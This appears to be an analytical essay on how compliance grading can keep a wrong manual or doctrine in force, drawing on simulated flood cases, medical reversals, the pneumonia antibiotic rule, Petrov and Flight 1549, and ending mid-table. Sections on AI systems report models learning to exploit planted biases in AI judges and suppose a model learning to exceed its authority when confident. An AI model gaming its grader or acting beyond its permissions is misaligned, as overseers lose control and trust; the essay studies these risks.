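Compliance scores can't show whether officials have stopped thinking, since a thoughtful official and an obedient one both follow a good manual. The county can tell them apart only by including cases where the manual is wrong.

Someone first has to establish that the conventional answer is wrong without relying on the opinion of the people taking the test. A simulator helps because its designer sets the odds and costs. For instance, a file might contain the old manual with its 15% threshold for evacuation, a 10% chance of failure, and a recent count of the families living behind the levee. Evacuation has the lower expected cost, but the manual prescribes staying because the chance of failure is below its threshold.

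The county should prepare three versions of each case, one with a correct manual, one with a wrong manual and one with no manual. If people choose evacuation without a manual but stay when they have the wrong one, the manual is changing their decision. If they stay both without a manual and with the wrong one, they may not understand the evidence, and changing the grade won't fix that. Each person should get only one version of a case, because they would remember it if they saw it again.

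The county should also ask people, in a note that doesn't affect their grade, whether they see any reason to doubt the manual. Some will notice the error and follow the manual anyway. They need a safe way to depart from it, while those who miss the error need better training.

Correct manuals have to make up a good part of the test, or people could pass by always departing from the manual. Suppose a county tests 100 files of each kind before and after it introduces compliance grades.

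| | Departs when the manual is wrong | Departs when the manual is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| After | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The grades have prevented 10 needless departures and 40 necessary ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the manual is wrong in practice. If it is wrong in 5% of real cases, accuracy rises from about 84% to 91%. If it is wrong in 30%, accuracy falls from 77.5% to 72.5%. Accuracy doesn't change if the manual is wrong in 20% of cases. These figures treat all mistakes as equally harmful, so the county should use expected loss instead if staying wrongly does far more harm than leaving needlessly.

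This test needs about 95 cases per group to detect a fall in correct departures from 60% to 40%, whereas the same formula gave about 1,140 per group for comparing rates of rare disasters. The estimate of 95 assumes independent answers, so the county couldn't learn much about its other officials from a hundred answers by one official.

The county should also test the graders by giving them two answers to a case where the manual is wrong. One answer correctly departs from the manual and gives good reasons, and the other follows the manual and makes the mistake. If the second answer gets the higher grade, the county will know that the grades reward conformity and can fix this before anyone learns from them.

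The planted errors should vary, and the files containing them should look ordinary. If every error is an outdated population figure, officials will learn to check the population and may still miss an error in the evacuation route. Even a varied test covers only the kinds of error its designers can think of.

### What has been measured in AI systems

A model trained against a verifier is in much the same position as Prendergast's worker. Its reward depends on agreeing with a verifier that may not have the right answer, and over many attempts it can learn what the verifier accepts. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns the reward, so the model, unlike Prat's expert, doesn't need to want a good reputation.

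Wang, Hao and colleagues came closest to measuring whether grades teach conformity. They planted biases in an AI judge, such as a bonus for self-praise, and most of the models learned to exploit them. So a reward can teach a model to meet a standard that its trainers know is wrong. But a bonus for self-praise isn't a rule for making decisions, and the researchers tested whether models would exploit a hidden bias, not whether they would question written guidance.

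Atkinson's small models agreed closely with their rule about students, but that doesn't show whether they would detect a student for whom the rule was wrong. Lai, Ou and colleagues found a preference for reference texts, which suggests that some AI judges would mark down an answer that correctly departs from the reference. None of these experiments measured whether grading a model on doctrine makes it less likely to detect that the doctrine is wrong.

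A trainer could measure this in a model more easily than a county could measure it in its staff. A saved copy of the model carries over nothing from the previous file, so the trainer can give the same copy all three versions of every case, and can repeat the test after each stage of training.

The timing matters because training can eliminate departures. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a case where the manual is wrong. Five attempts depart from the manual and get a reward of 0, and three follow it and get 1. The average is 0.375, so training makes the five correct answers less likely and the three wrong ones more likely. Once all eight attempts follow the manual, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing more from the case. Even if the trainer then corrects the reward, there may be no departures left to reward. The trainer should therefore test the model early and keep copies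 from before its departures disappeared.

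## Checking whether the grades keep a mistaken doctrine in force

In a simulated flood, the designer knows when the manual is wrong and can watch who follows it anyway. With real floods, someone has to discover the mistake from results, and compliance grades can prevent that in four steps:

1. The grade penalises departures, so officials stop making them.
2. Nobody tries the alternative, so nobody records how well it works.
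3. When the manual is due for revision, its editors find only cases where officials followed it, and see no evidence for a change.
4. The new edition repeats the old rule, and the county grades officials against it again.

Entrenchment occurs when a mistaken doctrine survives because grading discourages the departures that would expose it. This can happen without anyone being stubborn or dishonest. It can end if evidence comes from outside, such as from a neighbouring county with a different manual.

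### How long the evidence takes to build up

Suppose doctrine succeeds in 60% of cases, an untried alternative would succeed in 70%, and a region has 100 cases a year. At 5% significance and 80% power, the time needed to detect the difference is

years = 7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 ÷ departures a year + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ other cases a year) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)²

The region keeps using the worse method while it waits. Each case handled by doctrine is 10 percentage points less likely to succeed, so 100 such cases lead to 10 avoidable failures on average.

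| Share of cases that depart from doctrine | Years to detect the difference | Avoidable failures in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 35 |
| 20% | 11 | 85 |
| 5% | 35 | 330 |
| 1% | 167 | 1,650 |
| None | Never | 10 a year, indefinitely |

The region has enough cases but too few departures from doctrine. Even if it knew doctrine's 60% success rate exactly, it would need about 165 departures to show that the alternative was better. At five departures a year, that would take 33 years, and few doctrines face the same conditions for that long.

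These figures also assume that officials choose at random when to depart from doctrine, but they don't. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases are hard. Doctrine succeeds in 40% of the hard cases and 65% of the others, and the alternative does 10 points better in both, so the averages are still 60% and 70%. If officials risk the penalty only when a case looks desperate, all five departures each year will be in hard cases and will succeed 50% of the time. The other 95 cases will succeed 61% of the time. The better method then looks 11 points worse, and more years of data make the editors more confident in that wrong conclusion.

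The bias can also favour departures. An official who departs only after seeing clear evidence that the manual doesn't fit will succeed more often than colleagues who depart routinely. Either way, the editors need to know why each official departed, but officials who fear a penalty have a reason not to write that down.

### How often established practice fails a test

Medicine has the best record of what happens when researchers test accepted practice. In *A decade of reversal*, Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 (40%), the practice turned out no better than a lesser treatment, a result the researchers call a reversal. Another 138 reaffirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 did neither.

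The share of trials of established practice that end in reversal depends heavily on which journals researchers search. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals. Their counts imply 1,644 trials of established practice, so the rate was about 24%. In cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* gives 64 reversals among 495 such trials, or 13%.

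We can't infer from these figures what share of all medical practice is mistaken, because researchers don't choose practices to test at random. They may prefer to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. If researchers had tested a tenth of all practices and 40% of those had failed, the true share of failures could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. A single trial can also be wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found that systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from many studies, confirmed 53% of their reversals. For the rest, reviews were inconclusive or didn't exist.

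Still, many practices that experts had endorsed failed, including a protective measure for stroke patients. National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs, although few trials had tested them in these patients. When researchers randomly assigned about 2,500 patients to wear stockings or go without, clots formed in 10% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without, and the stockings group had more adverse events (5% against 1%). A ward that fitted stockings on every stroke patient could not have learned this from its own records.

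Evidence against a practice doesn't always end it. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014) warn in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* that supporters of an entrenched practice may misread or distort the results that count against it.

### Antibiotics within four hours

The clearest case of a grade keeping a doubtful rule in force comes from American emergency departments. Two large studies of past Medicare patients had found fewer deaths among pneumonia patients who got antibiotics early, according to the *Measure Information Form* of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. In 2004 CMS, the agency that later introduced the sepsis standard SEP-1, cut the time limit for giving antibiotics in its existing measure from eight hours to four, a change that NEJM Clinician calls inexplicable. Hospitals' scores on the measure were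 public.

The score was the percentage of patients with a final diagnosis of pneumonia who got their first dose of antibiotics in time. Suppose 100 people arrive with a cough and breathlessness, and 60 have pneumonia. A doctor who immediately gives antibiotics to all 100 scores 100%, because the 40 unnecessary treatments aren't counted. A doctor who waits for clear X-rays and treats 48 of the 60 in time scores 80%.

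Robert Wachter, a hospital physician who wrote about the measure for the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog, says that doctors used to keep investigating an uncertain case until they had a diagnosis. The four-hour limit gave them a strong incentive to treat first. He also points out that the original studies covered patients known to have pneumonia, whereas an emergency doctor sees people who might have it. Nobody field-tested the measure, and many of the people who proposed and endorsed it had done the research behind it.

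*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) compared 255 patients admitted to one community hospital under an eight-hour limit with 293 admitted under a four-hour limit. Under the shorter limit, the odds that a patient met standard criteria for pneumonia on admission were 39% lower. The share of patients whose emergency doctor's diagnosis fitted the criteria by discharge fell from 62.0% to 53.9%, though this second difference is borderline and could be due to chance. The average wait for antibiotics fell only from 167 minutes to 158, so the hospital seems to have lost accuracy without gaining much speed.

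*Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, by Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. According to The Hospitalist, the share of patients whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from about 76% in 2003 to 59% in 2005, and patients got more antibiotics on average. American Medical News (2008) mentions another study that linked overuse of antibiotics under the measure to a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection, at a small rural hospital.

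National data don't show the same harm. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) covers 13,042 emergency visits by adults with chest and breathing symptoms between 2001 and 2005. The share of visits in which doctors diagnosed pneumonia went from 10% before public reporting to 11% afterwards, and the share in which they gave antibiotics went from 34% to 35%. If doctors had been diagnosing pneumonia too readily, both figures should have risen more. But the survey data didn't show whether any diagnosis was right, so accuracy may still have fallen. The harm may also have been worse in hospitals that were paid according to their scores, but the researchers couldn't identify those hospitals.

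CMS and the Joint Commission changed the rule before anyone had settled this. ACEP's *Joint Commission to Extend Time to Antibiotic Administration* reports that a six-hour version became official for patients discharged from October 2007, and that hospitals could exclude patients whose diagnosis had been unclear on arrival. The four-hour version ran until the end of 2008. The six-hour version ran until the end of 2011, according to *Joint Commission retires 4 out of 6 measures*. It took nearly four years to relax the limit and eight to drop it.

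A grade kept this rule in force, but some evidence was still available. Compliance was never total, and *Antibiotic timeframe now six hours* gives a rate of about 79% for the third quarter of 2006. The limit had also changed on a known date, so researchers could compare patients before and after the change without needing any doctor to break the rule.

### Columbine, Grenfell and Fukushima

In three emergencies, doctrine failed visibly and people died, but grades had much less to do with it.

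In April 1999, two students at Columbine High School in Colorado shot and killed 13 people, then killed themselves. American police had trained the first officers to arrive at such a scene to surround the building and wait for a specialist team. This makes sense when a gunman is holding hostages, because time helps the negotiators. At Columbine it gave the gunmen more time, and the first specialist officers went in about 45 minutes after the shooting began. A wounded teacher bled to death before medical help reached him. But the gunmen had shot all 13 victims within about 17 minutes, so we can't tell how many of them a faster entry would have saved.

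Within a few years, many police forces had changed this doctrine and were training the first officers on the scene to go in at once. Training and habit, rather than a published score, seem to have kept the old doctrine in use, and the habit persisted after the doctrine changed. In 2022, more than twenty years after Columbine, officers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, waited 77 minutes to confront a gunman because commanders treated him as barricaded.

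In June 2017, a fire that began in one flat of Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. British doctrine was that residents of tower blocks should stay put unless the fire reached their own flat, on the assumption that walls and floors would contain it. Grenfell's cladding carried the fire up the outside of the building. The fire brigade kept giving the "stay put" advice for nearly two hours after the first emergency call. The public inquiry's first report (2019) concluded that commanders should have abandoned the advice about an hour earlier.

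The doctrine suits sound buildings, where most residents are safer in their flats than on a smoky staircase, and it had worked in many ordinary fires. But those successes don't show whether it works in a building that fails to contain fire. A 2009 fire at Lakanal House, another London tower, had killed six people and given an early warning. The brigade brought in new evacuation procedures around 2021, twelve years after Lakanal and four after Grenfell.

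National guidance before 2017 already called for commanders to plan for a fire in which staying put became unsafe, so they could have ordered an evacuation without breaking the written rules. The inquiry found that belief in "stay put" was so strong in the London brigade that departing from it was practically unthinkable, and that the brigade hadn't trained its commanders to recognise when to do so. Commanders were following a habit that removing a compliance grade would not have changed.

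After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, the government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave, including hospital patients. Some travelled for hours on buses without medical care. Tanigawa and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2012 that more than 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation, probably from causes such as cold, dehydration and their existing illnesses. For frail patients, staying indoors briefly with staff and supplies would probably have been safer than the journey, although the hospitals were running short of both.

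The fault in the order to evacuate hospitals came to light within days, because the evacuation itself killed patients. Guidelines issued from 2012 onward allow for sheltering patients who would be at risk if moved. Neither a grade nor long habit explains the original order, since Japan had almost no experience of evacuating hospitals near a nuclear plant. But a drill score like the one for American plants would have missed the problem, because it doesn't test the emergency plan itself.

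Of the four doctrines, only the pneumonia rule clearly stayed in force because of a grade. This doesn't show that grades rarely entrench doctrine, because the list includes only doctrines whose faults were discovered. It can't include a doctrine that nobody departs from and that never fails spectacularly.

### When courts judge people by custom

Courts also grade protective actions when they decide whether someone was negligent. They ask whether the person took reasonable care, and they count what others in the same trade usually do as evidence. In malpractice cases, American courts have traditionally let the medical profession's customs largely settle the question.

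The legal scholars Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that judging care by custom taxes innovators and subsidises people who copy existing methods. Suppose the customary treatment harms 4 patients in 100 and a new one harms 3. A doctor who uses the customary treatment is safe from lawsuits, while a doctor who uses the new one expects to pay 100 units for each harmed patient, or 3 units per patient treated. Doctors will therefore tend to avoid the new treatment even though it is safer, and hospitals will collect little data on it.

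The argument holds only if courts excuse harm done by customary methods and the innovator gains too little from the improvement to make up for the risk. The first condition doesn't always hold. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a gale because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Only some tugs carried radios, so the owners hadn't broken any general custom. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts have the final say on what care requires.

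This ruling gives people a reason to leave an outdated custom, especially when the better method is cheap and already available. It gives less help to someone trying an unproven method. A tug owner could be liable for not having a radio, but a doctor whose new treatment goes wrong still has to persuade a court that departing from custom was reasonable. The court hears the case only after the harm, so the outcome bias described earlier can affect its judgment.

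An official measure can work like a custom. *Could TJC's antibiotic standard get you sued?* raises the possibility of a patient using a late dose of antibiotics as evidence against a doctor. Christopher Fee, an emergency physician and one of Wachter's co-authors, said he knew of no such lawsuit. But fear of one can still change what doctors do.

### When strict compliance exposes the fault

Defenders of compliance grades can reply that mistakes in a doctrine are easier to see when everyone follows it. People often blame a failure on how someone carried out the procedure, as some surgeons did when Ontario's checklists produced disappointing results. They can't do that if everyone followed the procedure exactly.

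If officials always follow the manual, its failure can be detected years sooner. Suppose the manual is expected to succeed in 70% of cases, but the real figure is 60%. With full compliance, the region needs fewer than 200 cases, or two years, to show the shortfall. Now suppose officials follow the manual in only 60% of cases and otherwise use a better alternative, but nobody records which method they used. The overall success rate is then 64%. It takes about 500 cases, or about five years, to show that this rate is below 70%, and even then nobody can tell whether the manual or the improvisation is at fault.

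The reply is sound, but it depends on the manual having given an expected figure. Without one, 60% may seem the best anyone could do. Results under full compliance can also show only that the doctrine falls short, not that an alternative works better. And the reply doesn't help in cases like the hospital network, where a successful action and a wasted one look the same.

Compliance is more informative when the doctrine changes. If every hospital moves from an eight-hour limit to a four-hour one on the same date and complies consistently before and after, researchers can compare the two limits fairly cleanly. If the limit never changes, perfect compliance gives them no data on the alternative, however long it lasts. So strict grading is less dangerous for a doctrine that its authors regularly revise and test than for one they leave alone.

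### AI models that keep outdated guidance

AI models can perpetuate an old doctrine even without grades, because they learn from text written over many years, and older advice has had longer to spread. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions for which the expert verdict had changed. Asked to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing would give it 33% of the time. The training data of one model, OLMo, provides better evidence, because the older reviews appeared in it more often than the newer ones.

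Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, used a test that separates outdated answers from other mistakes. Each of their 721 questions offered the current guideline's answer, an outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current answer 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and either of the other two wrong answers 2.9%, so most of its wrong answers were outdated ones.

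But when asked what a guideline had said in an earlier year, the models were only about a quarter to a half as accurate as they were on current guidelines. They seem to have learned advice from many years without reliably linking it to the right year.

An obvious remedy is to give the model the new guideline. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues did this in October 2026 with 14 models and 1,709 guideline revisions (*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*). An AI judge scored the answers, and two clinicians checked a sample.

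| Model | Recognised the change | Gave clinically correct advice | Applied the change fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest tested | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small model | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Outdated content accounted for less than half of the small model's shortfall. It appeared in only 5.9% of answers, and the model more often left out a condition or got the strength of a recommendation wrong. The model kept outdated content most often when the revision adjusted an existing rule, for example by changing how strongly to recommend a treatment (10.7%), and less often when the revision added a new rule (3.0%). Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3%, but didn't significantly increase the share of changes it applied fully.

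Rewarding models for compliance could make them more likely to keep old guidance, but this research doesn't show that it does, because none of these researchers trained a model on such a reward. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a European guideline that in 2024 recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for a cancer of the urinary tract. The 2025 edition removed the recommendation after the drug lost its American approval for that cancer. If a trainer were still using a rubric from 2024, a model that had learned of the withdrawal would lose points for leaving the drug out.

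### Feedback between a model and its users

If many officials consult the same AI model, and its developers train it on what those officials later say, its training data can repeat its own earlier answers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes this process mathematically. Each person regularly gets a noisy but unbiased measurement of some fact. The AI system combines everyone's opinions and reports the result, and people revise their opinions towards it. The system then treats the revised opinions as new evidence, though they partly repeat what it told people before.

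The outcome depends on the number of people, on how far the AI system trusts each person, and on how far each person trusts the AI system. A trust of 1 means treating the other's opinion as being as reliable as it claims to be, and 0 means ignoring it. The group settles on a false belief if

number of people × AI system's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI system > 1

With 50 officials and a trust of 0.1 each way, the product is 0.5, and everyone eventually learns the truth. With a trust of 0.2 each way, the product is 2, and the recycled evidence multiplies with each round and soon outweighs the genuine readings, which arrive at a steady rate. If the early readings at a levee happened to be reassuring, the officials could become certain that it was safe, and later warnings would hardly change their minds.

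The model leaves out important safeguards, because its officials never realise that the AI system is repeating their own views and don't fact-check its answers. Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of such a loop in about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT. After each of three updates to the underlying models, the range of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion began to shrink, or to shrink faster. But when they followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant fall. The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and a narrower range of ideas doesn't show that users' beliefs are false.

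A fixed rule can also start to look right because people adapt to it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) includes an experiment in which 201 people made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round what an AI system had predicted they would do. The system's prediction method never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's choices moved towards its predictions. A county's manual could have the same effect. If its rule is always to stay, the county has no reason to keep buses or practise evacuations, so an official who departs from the manual will probably evacuate the town badly, and the failure will look like evidence that the manual was right.

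Developers may be able to weaken such loops by training a model to track where its information came from. In the simulations in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), people repeated an AI system's reports without adding any evidence. Training the models to track the source of each report reduced three measures of the resulting error by 65% to 91%. Such training would stop a model from counting the same reassuring gauge reading twice, but it couldn't show what would have happened if someone had ordered an evacuation when nobody did.

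## Grading a departure from doctrine

A county that wants to hear about faults in its manual can't penalise every departure from it. But if it rewards the departures that end well, it is grading by results. A grader has to ask what the official knew when choosing and why the manual didn't fit the case.

### Five questions

1. Did the official record a reason before the result, or can the grader recover one from messages, logs or calls made at the time?
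2. Did the reason rest on a feature of the case that the doctrine's authors did not foresee?
3. Would the same reason have justified the same act if the result had been bad?
4. Did the official have the authority to depart?
5. Was there a cheaper or more easily reversed step that would have dealt with the danger?

The official who evacuates at a 10% risk, below the outdated manual's 15% threshold, first writes in the log that hundreds of families have moved in behind the levee since the manual came out. The levee then holds. The reason still justifies the order, because evacuating had half the expected cost of staying. Putting buses on standby and moving only the hospital's patients would have been cheaper at first, but its expected cost was higher, at 33 units against 25. If the county lets officials override the threshold, this departure passes every question.

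If nobody can find a reason that predates the result, the grader can't give credit for one, though the official may have had one. If the manual's writers knew about the feature and decided it didn't matter, the official needs better evidence than a difference of opinion. If the reason holds up only when the result is good, the official gambled, which is easier to see in a file that omits the result. Acting without authority is a fault even when the judgement was excellent, so the grader should note it separately. The deduction for missing a less harmful step should roughly match the harm that step would have avoided.

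### A lucky departure that fails

Now suppose the manual's threshold is 5%, which is about right, and the chance of failure is 20%. The official lets everyone stay and the levee holds. The next morning the official explains that the river had already peaked upstream, and the local paper praises a cool head. (This case is invented.)

| Question | What the file shows |
|---|---|
| A reason from before the result? | No. The official decided at 22:00, and the upstream gauge first showed the peak at 23:40. |
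| A feature the authors did not foresee? | No. The official had complained about two recent false alarms, but anyone who sets a threshold of 5% expects many of them. |
| Justified if the levee had failed? | No. Staying had an expected cost of 100 units and evacuating 30. |
| Authority to depart? | No. The manual lets an official delay the order only if the engineer agrees, and nobody called the engineer. |
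| A cheaper step? | Yes. Standby buses and an early move for the hospital's patients would have cut the expected cost of staying from 100 units to 63. |

The explanation about the upstream peak is true, and would probably convince a grader who didn't compare the two times.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where Soviet officers watched satellite data for American missile launches. The computers reported one launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) suggests that high clouds above a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into a satellite's sensors.

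The popular account is that Petrov disobeyed orders and prevented a nuclear war. To grade him, we have to separate what he knew, what the procedure required, and how the authorities treated him afterwards.

Petrov knew that the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. He also knew that the satellite system was new and flawed, and he believed that the United States would start a war with a massive attack, not five missiles. The rating itself made him suspicious. He told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that a signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that it could have passed them all in those conditions. Radar operators reported no missiles, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds. According to Forden and colleagues, radar could give about 15 minutes' warning and satellites perhaps 30, so radar might have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack,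 and Petrov decided in under five.

Accounts of the procedure conflict. The BBC article calls Petrov's decision a breach of instructions, because the protocol tied the assessment to the computer readouts. It also says he chose not to report the launches, but then describes him phoning army headquarters to report a malfunction. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes his job as checking the warnings and passing on his assessment, and he did both. His departure was therefore narrower than the legend suggests, since it lay in relying on more than the readouts and not in failing to report.

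The aftermath doesn't show whether Petrov decided well. Investigators questioned his conduct, and he believed they wanted a scapegoat for a faulty system. He received a reprimand, officially for mistakes in the logbook and not for his decision. He later said that if the authorities had decorated him, someone would have had to take the blame, above all the system's designers.

Petrov does well on the five questions, though not perfectly. His phone call shows that he reached his conclusion before anyone knew the result, but his detailed reasons come from interviews he gave years later. Whatever the motive for the reprimand, a grader would want a fuller log. In a TIME interview that the AI Incident Database reposted, he also said that he didn't want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war. That can't count as a reason for departing from doctrine, because it would justify dismissing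 every alarm, including a real one. The small number of missiles and the suspicious rating are better reasons, because they were specific to this alarm and the protocol made no allowance for them.

The hardest question is whether Petrov's call would have been right if the missiles had been real, since he put the odds at 50-50. The answer depends on what his superiors would have done with his report. Pavel Podvig, one of Forden's co-authors, argues on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that the alarm went up the chain automatically and that at least three levels of command assessed it after Petrov's. He also argues that the Soviet Union would not have launched before nuclear explosions on its own soil, and that a confirmed alarm would at most have led to a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. If Podvig is right, wrongly reporting a false alarm would have slowed preparations,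 while wrongly confirming an attack would have moved frightened leaders a step closer to launching. In that case, Petrov probably didn't save the world, but his choice was defensible even at 50-50 odds.

An officer who thinks the odds are 50-50 can take the smaller step of saying so. "I think this is a malfunction, but I'm not sure" gives commanders more information than "false alarm". Chatham House reports that Petrov passed on the facts along with his judgement, which comes close to this.

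### US Airways Flight 1549, 2009

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of birds soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the plane on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five of them with serious injuries.

The river landing was consistent with the checklist, which told the crew to choose the best place for a forced landing or a ditching, although it is famous as a bold improvisation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, examined the alternatives with simulators. In the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), pilots who turned towards an airport immediately after losing thrust landed successfully in 8 of 15 runs. One more run,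 which included a 35-second delay for the crew to recognise the problem and choose a course, failed.

Using the 8 successes against Sullenberger assumes that he knew at once what the simulator pilots knew in advance. One delayed run is weak evidence that a return was impossible, but there were other reasons to choose the river. He told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", and a direct return would have taken the aircraft across Manhattan. The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival.

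The clearer departure, though smaller, came when Sullenberger started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity, before the checklist called for it. Airbus had designed the checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where crews have time to try restarting the engines, and had not considered writing one for low altitude. In US Airways' training exercises, at least one engine always restarted. The checklist put starting the power unit after a restart attempt with two 30-second waits. The crew finished about a third of the three-page list and never reached that step. The NTSB found that starting the unit early kept the electrical power on and preserved the flight controls' protection against stalling.

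The captain's departure from the checklist passes easily. The timing is on record, the aircraft obviously needed electricity with both engines failing, and the checklist was not designed for a failure so close to the ground. The captain had the authority to depart from it. Starting the auxiliary power unit had almost no downside, so it would have been the right decision even if the aircraft had broken up on the water.

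Sullenberger's use of the flaps is harder to grade. The checklist called for setting 3 in a ditching, but when the first officer offered more flap, he said to stay at 2. He later told interviewers that setting 3 would have added drag without lowering the stall speed much, and that he wanted enough energy to slow the descent at the end. The NTSB noted that setting 3 would have allowed a lower airspeed but judged his choice reasonable. The cockpit recording shows that he chose setting 2 deliberately, but he gave his reasons after the successful landing, so a grader should give those reasons somewhat less weight.

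A good decision can also be carried out imperfectly. The aircraft flew 15 to 19 knots below the lowest normal speed for the last 200 feet, which contributed to a hard touchdown and damage to the fuselage. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload. *Survival on the Hudson (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2010) reports that the investigators agreed with the public's sense that fortunate circumstances had also contributed to everyone's survival.

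### How institutions permit departures

The US aviation rule 14 CFR 91.3, published in eCFR as *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command the final authority on operating the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules in the same part of the code, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A pilot with a fire on board may therefore ignore an assigned altitude to reach a runway, but may not skip unrelated rules.

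Afterwards, the pilot must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report if the agency's head asks for one. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) requires a pilot who departs from an air traffic clearance to tell controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance. Controllers can then move other aircraft out of the way. A county could copy both requirements by having officials announce a departure at once and explain it in writing later.

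Armed forces often reduce the need for departures by leaving more of the method open. The U.S. Army calls this "mission command" and defines it partly as enabling "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". A county might do the same by telling its officials to get everyone out of the lowest streets before the river covers the bridge, instead of listing which roads to use. An official who switches to boats would then still be following the order.

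An officer given this freedom has to achieve the stated purpose within its limits, and the commander has to accept some risk and check what happens. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) lists risk acceptance and verification as principles of mission command. But almost any successful act can seem to have served a vague purpose. "Protect the public" would cover both evacuating and staying, so the commander has to write the intent narrowly enough that an officer could fail to meet it.

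### One score or two

A county that wants both obedience and judgement could, for example, have graders score each out of 100, then report the two scores separately or average them into one.

| Decision | Compliance | Judgement | Combined score | What two separate scores suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a sound manual for good reasons | 100 | 100 | 100 | Nothing needs fixing |
| Follows a manual that the evidence shows is wrong | 100 | 20 | 60 | Train the official and review the manual |
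| Departs for good reasons | 0 | 100 | 50 | Review the manual |
| Departs for poor reasons | 0 | 20 | 10 | Train or discipline the official |

The obedient mistake gets a higher combined score than the sound departure. The county could reverse the order by giving judgement more than about 56% of the weight, but the combined score would still lose information. With 60% on judgement, a sound departure and a decision that follows the manual with a judgement score of 33 both score 60.

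Separate scores work only if the county uses them separately. If a promotion board adds them up, officials are again judged on a combined score. It is better to let the judgement score affect the official's career and have a low compliance score trigger a review of the file, with a penalty only if the official had no authority to depart. The county should also score judgement in a random sample of compliant decisions. Otherwise only officials who depart have to defend their reasoning, and that burden alone may discourage departures.

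### When conformity is the aim for an AI system

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a single reward, so a trainer has to combine the two scores. A bonus for good departures carries a risk with a model that it doesn't carry with an official. The trainer wants the model to depart from the manual when the evidence shows that the manual is wrong. But the model may learn a broader habit, such as exceeding its authority whenever it assigns high confidence to its own estimate, because both habits can earn the same reward in training.

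Even a model that learns the intended lesson can depart from the manual too often. Suppose it departs in 80% of the cases where the manual is wrong and in 10% of those where the manual is right. If a trainer plants an error in half of the simulated cases, about 89% of the model's departures will be correct. If the manual is wrong in only 5% of real cases, the same model departs correctly in 4% of all cases and wrongly in 9.5%, so only about 30% of its departures are correct.

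A trainer may reasonably want the system to follow the manual on limits to its authority. The trainer could reward the quality of a recommendation, whether or not it agrees with the manual, but give zero whenever the system takes an action it had no permission to take, even if that action saved the town. This is easier to check than judgement, because the trainer needs to know only whether the system sounded the sirens itself, not whether evacuation was right. The drawback is that the system will at some point hold back when nobody answers and acting would have saved lives.

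Aviation law keeps emergency authority with a person even when nobody is on board the aircraft. eCFR's *In-flight emergency* gives a drone's remote pilot the same power to break rules and the same duty to report as an airliner's pilot.

### Acting on a departure or proposing it

A system that can't depart from doctrine on its own can still propose a departure to a human, who will stop some mistakes but take time to answer. Suppose a correct departure saves 100 units if it happens at once, and a wrong one loses 40. The human approves 90% of correct proposals and 20% of wrong ones. The table gives the average benefit for each departure the system would make.

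| | Simulator: 89% of departures correct | Real use: 30% correct |
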